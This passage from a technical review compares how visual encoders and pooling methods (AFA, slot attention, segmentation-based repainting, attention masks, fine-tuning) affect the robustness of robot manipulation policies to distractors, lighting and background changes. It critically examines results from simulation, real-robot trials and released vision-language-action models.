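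AFA gave the highest success in the changed scenes for 11 of the 14 encoders and roughly tripled success for some, including VC-1, MAE and VIP. The exceptions were CLIP and the label-trained transformer, for which the global feature was best, and R3M, for which TokenLearner was slightly better. In the familiar scenes, AFA raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Since the encoders and demonstrations were identical, the gain in robustness came from the change in pooling.

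Using patch features was not enough by itself to make policies robust. Spatial Softmax did slightly better than AFA in the familiar scenes, but in the changed scenes it did worse than the global feature for all but three encoders. One reason may be that it gives the policy only the average position of each channel's response. If a channel responds equally strongly to the target at position 0.2 and a new object at 0.8, the policy receives 0.5, where there may be nothing.

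TokenLearner did poorly in both settings. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that its averaging discards spatial information and that its weights are unstable because they depend entirely on the current image. AFA's weights also depend on the image, through the keys, and differ from TokenLearner's in this respect only because AFA's query is fixed.

The encoders trained with masked prediction gained most from AFA. Masked autoencoding does not train the CLS token, so comparisons that use the global feature could rank such encoders too low.

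AFA also adds about 1.77 million trainable weights to a policy whose ordinary head has 0.59 million. To check whether size explained the gain, Tsagkas and colleagues, in an earlier paper, trained a deeper head with 1.65 million weights on the global feature. It was less robust than AFA, although they ran this check on only two tasks. In the same paper, they found that AFA barely helped with opening a drawer, probably because the handle belongs to a large object and the gripper's fingers never have to close.

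The real-robot results were consistent with the simulations. When everyday items were added as distractors in the blue-box task, the score of the policy using the global feature fell to 17.5%, while the score of the policy with AFA fell from 85.0% to 75.0%. Each score comes from 20 attempts, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it, so these are not rates of complete success. The policy without AFA failed to finish the task even with only one distractor.

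In the second task, a larger arm pushed a cube into an outline on the table. Both policies used frozen DINO features and 20 demonstrations, and both succeeded in four of five attempts in the familiar scene. After the researchers added toys and groceries, changed the lighting, or placed an emergency button on top of the cube, the policy with AFA succeeded in all eight attempts and the one without it in none. Eight attempts are too few to show that AFA always works, but equally good policies would produce a split this extreme less than once in 6,000 experiments.

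### Grouping patches into objects

Pooling with one query produces a single vector. The policy can instead receive several vectors, each describing one object. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) call these vectors object-centric features and compare them with global features and dense features (the full set of patch features).

Their method, slot attention, starts with a fixed number of vectors called slots. Each slot has a query and each patch has a key, as in AFA, but the slots compete for the patches, so a patch that strongly matches one slot contributes little to the others. Each slot is then updated using the patches that match it best, and the process repeats until the slots represent different parts of the scene. Training requires no labels because the slots learn by reconstructing the encoder's own features.

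Chapin and colleagues added slot attention with ten slots to a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They trained one version on everyday photographs and another on robot recordings, froze both, and then trained the same kind of transformer policy on each type of feature. The policies learned several tasks at once, in Meta-World and on a real arm that stacked bowls, put a screwdriver in a drawer, binned cans and racked plates. The table gives the success rates in changed scenes.

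| Encoder | Input to the policy | New objects, simulation | New textures, simulation | New lighting, simulation | New objects, real robot | New textures, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 196 patch features | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 196 patch features | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 49 patch features | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| VC-1 | Global feature | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
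| R3M | Global feature | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2 with slots, trained on photographs | 10 slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with slots, trained on robot recordings | 10 slots | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

The most controlled comparison is between plain DINOv2 and DINOv2 with slots trained on photographs, because both use the same frozen network. In simulation, the slots raised success by about 20 points with new textures and lighting but lowered it by 18 with new objects. On the real robot, they helped with both kinds of change, but each figure comes from only 48 attempts. However, the slot layer also had extra training, passes information from one frame to the next, and reduces 196 vectors to ten, and any of these differences could affect robustness.

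The advantage of object-centric features, which Chapin and colleagues call drastic, was large on the real robot but small in simulation, where the better slot model succeeded 49% of the time and Theia 47%, averaged over the three changes. R3M's 0% success rates are also surprising, since its policy succeeded more than 60% of the time in the familiar Meta-World scenes, and Xie and colleagues found that R3M performed well with new objects in a related simulator. The two teams used different policies, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

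Slots do worse with new objects because of what Chapin and colleagues call slot merging. If the scene contains more objects than there are slots, a distractor can end up in the same slot as the gripper or the target and corrupt its description. They tested this by changing the number of slots in the model trained on robot recordings, without retraining that model, and fitting a new policy for each number. Success with added objects was 34% with four slots, 46% with ten and 60% with 20.

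Increasing the number of slots from ten to 20 lowered success in the familiar scenes from 76% to about 61%, perhaps because the additional slots split relevant objects into parts and gave the policy more vectors to choose from. With 20 slots, added objects made almost no difference to success. This was partly because success in the familiar scenes had fallen, but success with added objects also rose, so the policy did become more robust. A robot in a tidy workspace would still do better with ten slots.

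Chapin and colleagues also tried cutting out each object with a separate segmentation network and encoding the cut-outs with DINOv2. Policies trained on these features failed to learn the tasks. The features captured each object's appearance but not its position, which a robot needs in order to reach it. The segmentation was also unstable from frame to frame.

### Repainting the image

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, also rely on a segmentation network but preserve positions by drawing its output as an image. SAM 3, a pretrained network that outlines whatever a text prompt names, finds the robot and the target object. The system then paints each in a fixed colour on a black background, and the policy receives only this picture. In a second version, shading on the target shows each part's estimated depth (distance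 from the camera). If the outlines are right, a new tabletop or a differently coloured target produces the same kind of picture.

The researchers trained the same small policy on either ordinary or repainted images. In a simulated lifting task, both policies succeeded 98.7% of the time in the familiar scene. On tables of new colours, the policy trained on ordinary images succeeded 18.4% of the time and the one trained on repainted images 90.7%. In a task of grasping a toy brick among unfamiliar objects, the rates were 15.0% and 93.3% respectively. The table shows results on a real arm, with 60 attempts per figure. The cabinet task used the version with depth.

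| Task | Input | Familiar scene | First new scene | Second new scene | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the marker labelled X | Ordinary image | 61.7% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 62% |
| Touch the marker labelled X | Repainted image | 88.3% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 7% |
| Close a cabinet | Ordinary image | 85.0% | 45.0% | 48.3% | 45% |
| Close a cabinet | Repainted image | 81.7% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 6% |

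To test which parts of the repainting matter, Ding and colleagues blacked out the background but left the robot and target in their original colours, then changed the target's colour. Success was 75.5% in the lifting task, against 89.5% with full repainting, and 12.7% in a microwave-closing task, against 85.3%. Removing the background therefore does not protect a policy that depends on the target's colour. Removing the robot from the picture was even worse, cutting success in the lifting task to 7.3% in the familiar scene. The policy evidently needs the gripper's position relative to the target.

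The pretrained segmentation network did not work well by itself. In one simulated task, its outline of the gripper did not overlap the true outline, and its outline of the target overlapped by 14% to 33%, measured as in the segmentation score. Ding and colleagues froze the network's original weights, added a few small trainable matrices, and trained these on outlines from the familiar scene. The overlap rose to about 99%, including on table colours absent from this training. Limited adaptation to one scene therefore does not always make a network fragile elsewhere, at least when it is trained to predict an object's outline. To do that, the network must follow the object itself, whereas many irrelevant cues can help it predict a demonstrated action.

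Repainting removes any object that the prompt does not name from the picture, even one the robot has to avoid, such as a cup standing between the gripper and the target. The approach therefore suits tasks in which someone can list all the relevant objects in advance. The policy also depends on the segmentation network at every step, which takes about 30 milliseconds per frame, plus 52 for depth.

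### Using masks only during training

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoid the dependence on a second network while the robot is working. They train a small network to mark the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction, using masks that people helped to annotate. During fine-tuning of a large policy, an additional loss compares these masks with the policy's attention. If $\bar a_i$ is the policy's average attention to patch $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's value there, the loss for one image is

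$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j \bar a_j} - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2.$$

Training minimises the usual action loss plus a multiple of this loss. After training, the policy runs on unaltered camera images without the mask network.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four released policies on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task. They then scattered three to five unrelated objects on the tabletop. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, calculated from their results.

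| Policy | Fine-tuning | Familiar scene | Added objects | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 78% | 34% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | With masks | 82% | 64% | 22% |
| OpenVLA | Ordinary | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | With masks | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Ordinary | 83% | 41% | 50% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | With masks | 88% | 71% | 19% |
| Motus | Ordinary | 86% | 53% | 39% |
| Motus | With masks | 89% | 79% | 12% |

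When objects were added, the masks helped on every task, and by much more than in the familiar scene. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm, average success over five tasks with distractors rose from 27% to 53%. The distractors included spare furniture parts, socks that had never appeared in training and an opened cabinet door. The experiments did not vary table texture by itself, so they mainly test robustness to clutter.

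The result also bears on whether better attention to objects causes robustness, which the correlation between the two did not show. The researchers changed the attention directly, and robustness improved. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in the familiar scene, overlap between the policy's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93, but the loss trains something close to this overlap, so the success rates are better evidence.

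When the gradient of the mask loss points against that of the action loss, Sun and colleagues remove the opposing component. Without this step, training became unstable. They did this in 11,152 of 20,000 steps and conclude that conflict between the two losses is common. However, two unrelated gradients would also conflict in about half of all steps, so the count alone is weak evidence that learning the actions pulls attention away from the relevant objects. The frequent conflicts early in training, when the policy's attention was still poorly placed, are more suggestive.

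### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

Tsagkas and colleagues argue for keeping the encoder frozen, because further training might dilute what it has already learned. The encoders in Sun and colleagues' large policies changed during training, as they do in most working robot policies. The case for fine-tuning is that it can greatly improve skill. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, the fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder scored 20 points higher on LIBERO than the frozen one. Fine-tuning did not produce high success with every encoder, however. A fine-tuned ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet reached only 74.5%, below the frozen DINOv2 encoder.

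LIBERO tests skill in familiar scenes. The developers see a hint of robustness in a second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, where the policy succeeded 75.8% of the time in clean scenes and 73.4% in randomised ones. But its training data included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes, so such scenes were not new to it. Two older policies without comparable pretrained encoders scored below 2% in the randomised scenes, though those scores come from other publications and differences in training data could account for part of the gap.

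How the policy reads the patch features also mattered here. The policy uses 48 learned queries, which work much like AFA's single query, to reduce the 256 patch features from each camera to 48 vectors. Passing on all 256 features instead lowered LIBERO success from 97.0% to 83.2%. Another form of compression, which penalises the amount of information the 48 vectors carry, lowered success from 95.8% to 33.0% on tasks where only the instruction identifies the goal, because the penalty suppressed the selection of patches that depends on the instruction.

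Fine-tuning can improve skill and reduce robustness in the same training run, as an invented example shows. Suppose the correct action is $s + d + 1$, where $s$ is the object's position and $d$ is a fine detail, such as the gap between the gripper's fingers. The value of $d$ is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ equally often, and the table's brightness $b$ is 1 in every demonstration. The pretrained encoder outputs $s$ and ignores $d$ and $b$, and the policy adds a learned offset $w_0$ to the encoder's output.

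With the encoder frozen, the best offset is 1, and every action is wrong by 0.5 because the policy cannot detect $d$. Fine-tuning lets the encoder's output change to $ps + qd + rb$, starting from $p = 1$ and $q = r = 0$. Gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to the starting point, which is $p = q = 1$ and $r = w_0 = 0.5$. The encoder now detects $d$, but its output also depends on the table's brightness, because brightness could supply the constant 1 as well as the offset could. On a table with $b = -1$, every action is wrong by 1.

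| Training | Error on the training table | Error on the new table |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on one table | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on both tables | 0 | 0 |

When the demonstrations show only one table, losing invariance does not raise the training loss. With both tables in the demonstrations, an exact fit requires $r = 0$, so fine-tuning preserves the invariance. The example leaves out a second cause of forgetting. In a large network, the same weights serve many purposes, so changing them to capture $d$ may disturb the response to tables even when training does not favour using $b$.

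The reward-trained agents show the same trade-off. Fine-tuning PIE-G's encoder reduced its scores on video backgrounds. Jones and colleagues' fully fine-tuned agents failed on the dark table, while partial fine-tuning usually did best. Sun and colleagues also cite studies in which large robot policies became fragile after fine-tuning. One of these, *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), reports that keeping more of the pretrained features improved robustness to visual changes.

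AFA and partial fine-tuning suit different problems. AFA can recover information that the patch features contain but the global feature obscures. It cannot recover details the encoder never represented, which require some retraining of the encoder or another sensor. To tell which problem a robot has, one can train a small network to predict the missing quantity, such as the finger gap, from the frozen patch features. If the prediction is accurate, better pooling may be enough. Otherwise, the encoder probably needs adapting, preferably with demonstrations on several tables.

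## Real robots and large released policies

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers usually run between ten and a hundred per policy, which limits the differences they can detect. When two policies each succeed about half the time, the gap must be about 40 points to be significant at the 5% level with 12 trials each, 25 points with 30 trials and 15 points with 90. A difference between two relative drops is even harder to detect, because it combines the errors of four success rates.

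### CAIP under new lights and among new objects

Sharma and colleagues trained CAIP to match what a person sees with what the person's hands do next. For a batch of $B$ clips, let $z_i$ be the features of image $i$, pooled with the help of the instruction, and let $h_j$ be the features of hand movement $j$, which covers 42 points on the two hands over 64 time steps. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i\cdot h_j + b)\big),$$

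where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if movement $j$ followed image $i$ and −1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Wallpaper rarely helps to predict a hand movement, so this loss gives the encoder little reason to represent it. A sink does help to predict washing, however, so the encoder could also learn to link surroundings with actions.

The test robot has two arms with five-fingered hands. Sharma and colleagues froze the weights of nine encoders and trained the same kind of policy with each, using 200 demonstrations per task (150 for pouring almonds). Each policy had 12 trials per task, with partial credit for tasks that have several stages. CAIP's average success rate over six tasks in the familiar scene was 76.0%, compared with 43.4% for SigLIP 2, 42.0% for both DINOv2 and MVP, and 17.4% for R3M.

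The researchers then changed the scene in three of the tasks (pulling a lamp chain, dispensing soap and folding shorts) for CAIP, MVP and the Qwen3.5 encoder. An extra bulb cast shadows across the workspace.

| Encoder | Familiar scene | Extra bulb | Dimmed lights | Two added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% | 43.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 9.7% |

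The Qwen policy had smaller relative drops in dim light and with the added objects, but it and CAIP lost almost the same share with the extra bulb (38% and 37%). Each average is from 36 trials. If each trial counts as a success or failure, the standard error of the relative drop in dim light is about 25 points for the Qwen policy and 11 for CAIP, so the 14-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Some of the Qwen policy's apparent robustness comes from the lamp task, where it succeeded once in 12 trials in the original light and twice in dim light.

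Soap dispensing allows a fairer comparison, because all three policies did it well in the familiar scene. CAIP started at 100% and lost 6% of its performance under the bulb, 25% in dim light and 15% with the added objects. The Qwen policy started at 72.9% and lost 20%, 23% and 17% in the same conditions. MVP started at 93.8% and lost 91%, 58% and 87%. With 12 trials per figure, only MVP's losses are large enough to be clear.

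Network size does not explain MVP's fragility, since CAIP and MVP are both large transformers that use 16-pixel image patches. But the policy received all of CAIP's patch features and only a single global vector from MVP. Sharma and colleagues chose the type of input for each encoder based on the policy's performance, which may have favoured skill in the familiar scene over robustness. MVP might have done better with learned pooling, which helped encoders of its kind most in Tsagkas and colleagues' tests.

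CAIP's training started from the weights of SigLIP 2, but the robustness tests included neither SigLIP 2 nor DINOv2. The results therefore don't show whether training on hand movements made CAIP more robust or whether its robustness came from SigLIP 2.

### Learning from the robot's own images

Only about 2% of CAIP's training images came from robot recordings. There is little evidence that an encoder trained mainly on such recordings would be more robust. In Dasari and colleagues' real-robot trials, the encoder trained on RoboNet did no better than most encoders trained on photographs or video, and the trials did not test changed backgrounds.

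Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *All-For-One*, trained a small encoder on the demonstrations of the task itself, with help from large pretrained networks. Their teacher policy receives the camera image, an outline of the relevant objects from the segmentation network SAM 2, and a depth map from another pretrained network. It has a separate small encoder for each of these inputs. A student policy, which receives only the camera image, then learns to copy the expert's actions and to produce features like the teacher's. Its loss is

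$$\|a_t - \hat a_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{m}\big(1 - \cos(z_t, z_t^m)\big),$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the student's action, $z_t$ is its feature vector, and $z_t^m$ is the teacher's vector for the image, the outline or the depth map. The weight $\lambda$ falls to zero as the student catches up with the teacher. The robot doesn't need the large networks once training ends.

Lee and colleagues compared this student with two other policies on a real arm that swept strawberries past a line, packed a toolbox and put objects in a bin. One was ACT with a ResNet-18 trained on the demonstrations, and the other used a fine-tuned Theia encoder. All three used the same type of policy head and 35 demonstrations per task. Each method had 30 trials per task across three training runs, and each trial's score was the share of the task's stages the robot completed.

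| Method | Familiar scene | Changed scenes | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 58.8% | 43.3% | 15.5 | 26% |
| Theia, fine-tuned | 58.5% | 43.1% | 15.4 | 26% |
| All-For-One | 64.5% | 52.6% | 11.9 | 18% |

Lee and colleagues write that their method degrades far less than the others, but its drop was only about 3.5 points smaller. Its nine-point lead in the changed scenes is more encouraging, but the evidence is still weak because, with three training runs per method, the standard error of that lead is about four points. Theia's pretraining had no visible benefit in either setting.

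Of every ten trials in changed scenes, two had a new desk mat, two had new lighting, two had added clutter, two had more widely scattered objects, and two combined all of these. The scores pool all ten trials, so readers can't tell which change the method resists. The pooled scores also include wider scattering, which isn't a distractor.

The team also tested in simulation whether training on images from the task itself improves an encoder. Policies using Theia, which learned its features from ImageNet photographs, succeeded 87.4% of the time across seven tasks. When a transformer learned the same kind of features from the tasks' demonstrations, success was 90.9%, and when it learned from outlines and depth maps, success was 96.6%. A much smaller convolutional student reached 92.6%, compared with 84.6% without a teacher. Images from the task therefore improved skill in familiar scenes, but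 the tests did not measure whether they make a policy more robust to a new tabletop.

The student also did better than its teacher, which succeeded 87.1% of the time. The teacher relies on the segmentation and depth networks at every step, and a mistake by either can make it fail. In one task, it succeeded in 87% of the trials where annotators saw no such mistake and in 45% of the others. Difficult trials may cause both the mistakes and the failures, but the teacher succeeded 94.4% of the time over the seven tasks when given the true outlines and depth, so the mistakes probably account for many of its failures. Any policy that needs a segmentation network while the robot is working, including those that Ding and colleagues trained on repainted images, can fail in the same way.

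### Different rankings in simulation and on hardware

Theia did better in Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, but only on the real robot. The robot pushes a peg into a hole or a book into a slightly too narrow gap on a shelf. The baseline policy uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on colour and depth images. The other policies received the same images plus one kind of extra input, such as features from DINOv2 or Theia, a mask of the held object, or a map of where that object touches or nearly touches its surroundings.

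In simulation, neither DINOv2 nor Theia improved on the baseline in the book task, and Theia made no difference in the peg task. On the real robot, adding Theia's features greatly improved success in the book task with both 192 and 288 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues suggest that Theia may work poorly on rendered images because it learned from photographs. If so, comparisons in simulation could understate how well encoders trained on photographs work on real robots.

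Masks of the held object helped in the simulated book task but not in the peg task, where the peg and the hole hide the surfaces that matter. The researchers expected the masks to lose their advantage when they turned the simulated camera by 30 and 60 degrees to hide more of the book. Only the policy with exact masks from the simulator got worse, while the one with SAM 2's imperfect masks kept its lead. Exact contact information was the only input that helped in every simulated setting, but a real robot's camera cannot supply it. A network that estimated the contacts from depth images did not help in the peg task, and on the real robot it helped only when combined with masks.

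Each policy had 30 trials on the real robot, ten with each of three unfamiliar books, so differences in success rate of less than about 25 percentage points are unreliable. Each combination of method and number of demonstrations also had only one trained policy. In simulation, Kim and colleagues found that the choice of demonstrations often affected success more than the random seed did, so real-robot rankings may partly reflect which demonstrations were used. They did not change the background or lighting, and their results mainly concern skill.

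The two teams may have got conflicting results with Theia because they used it differently. Lee and colleagues replaced the policy's encoder with Theia and fine-tuned it, whereas Kim and colleagues fed Theia's features into a network that was also learning from the raw image. The tasks and robots also differed.

Simulation and hardware agreed better in Sharma and colleagues' study. They tested six encoders on a real robot and on a simulated arm with different tasks, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. However, the size of the gaps between encoders differed greatly between the two settings. SigLIP 2 beat MVP by 28 points in simulation and by 1 on the real robot, while CAIP beat SigLIP 2 by 6 points in simulation and by 33 on the real robot. The scenes contained no distractors, so the agreement may not extend to rankings by robustness.

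### Released vision-language-action models

Developers of large released policies usually keep the encoder that came with the vision-language model they started from, rather than choosing one by testing alternatives. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) reports that SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ inherited their encoders this way, and that OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2.

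*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies on LIBERO's simulated tasks, changing one aspect of the situation at a time. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the ten policies, in percentage points, and the smallest and largest drops for individual policies.

| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 19 | 91 |
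| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Added or moved objects | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 | 65 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose hurt performance most, though neither is a pure distractor. Changes to lighting and background textures did less damage on average, but policies varied widely. Some barely reacted to new lighting, while OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4%.

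Fei and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the cameras. The three policies whose performance fell most under new lighting (OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA) use only an external camera. Other policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and its close view changes less with the lighting. When the researchers replaced the external image with a black frame, three of the policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

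A policy can also appear robust to backgrounds because it has memorised where things usually are. For five of the ten policies, adding unfamiliar objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target object lowered it a lot. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to reach for the original object. A new tablecloth won't affect a policy that goes to a memorised position, but that policy isn't using the image in a way that would help in a real kitchen.

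Combined changes were worse than the separate effects would predict. Let $s_{00}$ be success in the familiar scene, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ success with one change each, and $s_{11}$ success with both. Fei and colleagues use a measure that is negative exactly when

$$s_{11} < \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

If a policy always succeeds in the familiar scene and each change alone lowers its success to 80%, the measure is negative when success with both changes falls below 64%. It was consistently negative for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned by a different method, over 2,000 trials per condition. Xie and colleagues found instead that two changes together were usually about as hard as the harder one alone. The pairs in LIBERO-Plus included camera shifts and new starting poses, which may explain some of the disagreement.

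### The same encoders in different policies

LIBERO-Plus ranks whole systems, which differ in their cameras, training data and fine-tuning as well as their encoders. The OpenVLA policies in the table start from the same SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, so the differences between their results show how much the other parts can matter.

| Policy | Cameras | Familiar scene | New lighting | New backgrounds |
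|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | External | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | External | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | External and wrist | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Changing OpenVLA's fine-tuning method raised its success under new lighting from 4.4% to 68.2%, and adding a wrist camera raised it to 85.8%. Someone who compared only OpenVLA with a policy built on another encoder might therefore blame OpenVLA's encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, for a weakness that mostly comes from elsewhere. A wrist camera could also hide an encoder's sensitivity to light.

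Training data can have equally large effects. Fei and colleagues further trained an OpenVLA-OFT policy on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, textures and layouts. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and average success across all the changes rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with new lighting and backgrounds rose by only two or three points, partly because it was already above 90%. The same pipeline generated the training and test scenes, so the policy could still fail under kinds of change that the pipeline doesn't produce.

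### Shortcuts from fragmented robot data

Many released policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets that different laboratories recorded separately. Xing and colleagues found that three of these policies would pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks came from different datasets, so the policies had apparently learned to infer the task from the look of the scene. The team also deliberately caused this kind of error on a real robot by fine-tuning $\pi_0$, a large released policy, on data that paired each of two instructions with a different camera view. When they gave the second instruction from the first view, the robot carried out the first instruction.

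Their mathematical model explains why variety within each dataset isn't enough. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the background, and suppose that a collection consists of two equally large datasets that share no tasks or backgrounds. Within each dataset, task and background are independent. The background still reveals which dataset a scene came from, and this gives exactly one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this information by the average of the entropies of $u$ and $v$, which measure how varied the tasks and backgrounds are, and obtain

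$$\frac{2\, I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{4 + C},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of task and background within the two datasets. With a single task and background in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the ratio is 1. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common backgrounds in each, $C$ is 12 and the ratio is 0.25. But the background still provides one bit of information in both cases. A more varied collection makes the shortcut a smaller part of what the policy could learn, without making it less reliable.

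Overlap between the datasets can remove the shortcut. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the ratio that reaches zero when both datasets contain all the same tasks and backgrounds. As stated, this bound is too low, because the datasets must also contain them in similar proportions for the shortcut to disappear. Suppose both laboratories have a wooden and a white table and perform the same two tasks. If one laboratory uses the wooden table 90% of the time and performs the first task 90% of the time, and the other does each 10% of the time, the task can still be predicted correctly from the table in 82% of demonstrations.

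To measure how varied the real datasets are, the team compared the DINOv2 and SigLIP features of the first image in each recording. The robot datasets were several orders of magnitude less visually diverse than collections of web images, even DROID, a recent dataset designed to be diverse. The diversity score uses an exponential scale, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. With the team's setting, increasing the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the score by about 22,000.

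This model contains no encoder, so the correlation exists in the data regardless of which encoder a policy uses. The encoder can still affect how strongly the policy relies on that correlation, as in the matched-background example. Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen image augmentation reduced shortcuts in $\pi_0$, in simulation and on a real robot, which suggests developers can address some of the problem without replacing the encoder or collecting new data.

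### Swapping the encoder inside a released policy

Zeng and She isolated the encoder more directly. They replaced the encoder in SmolVLA (about 450 million weights) and $\pi_{0.5}$ (about 3.3 billion) with one of four others. They trained only a small layer that passes the new features to the rest of the policy, for 2,000 steps, and kept everything else frozen. Neither policy could complete LIBERO tasks as released, because both were set up for a different robot's actions, so the researchers measured the mean squared error between predicted and demonstrated actions. The table gives this error for the two strongest encoders on two groups of tasks.

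| Policy | Tasks | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Spatial | 0.0706 | 0.0734 |
| SmolVLA | Object | 0.0628 | 0.0675 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Spatial | 0.0267 | 0.0256 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Object | 0.0215 | 0.0217 |

SigLIP did better than DINOv2 in SmolVLA on both groups of tasks. In $\pi_{0.5}$, DINOv2 was about 4% better on the spatial tasks, and the two were nearly equal on the object tasks. Zeng and She conclude that the best encoder for a small policy isn't reliably the best for a large one. The evidence for a reversal is weak, since it comes from one group of tasks, and the two encoders tied in one of the three training runs on those tasks.

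The connection between encoder and policy had a much larger effect than the choice between SigLIP and DINOv2, which made a difference of at most about 7%. When Zeng and She passed each policy's original encoder through the same new layer, the error rose by 45% to 56% in SmolVLA and fell by 50% to 52% in $\pi_{0.5}$. A comparison of encoders inside a large policy could therefore easily measure how well each one fits the connecting layer.

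All of these measurements used ordinary LIBERO scenes and recorded actions, so they don't measure robustness to distractors. Zeng and She propose altered scenes as the next step. A useful test would swap different encoders into one policy, fine-tune each resulting policy on the same demonstrations with the same cameras, and run them all in scenes with new lighting and backgrounds. It should also include the original encoder with the new connecting layer, to separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of the swap.
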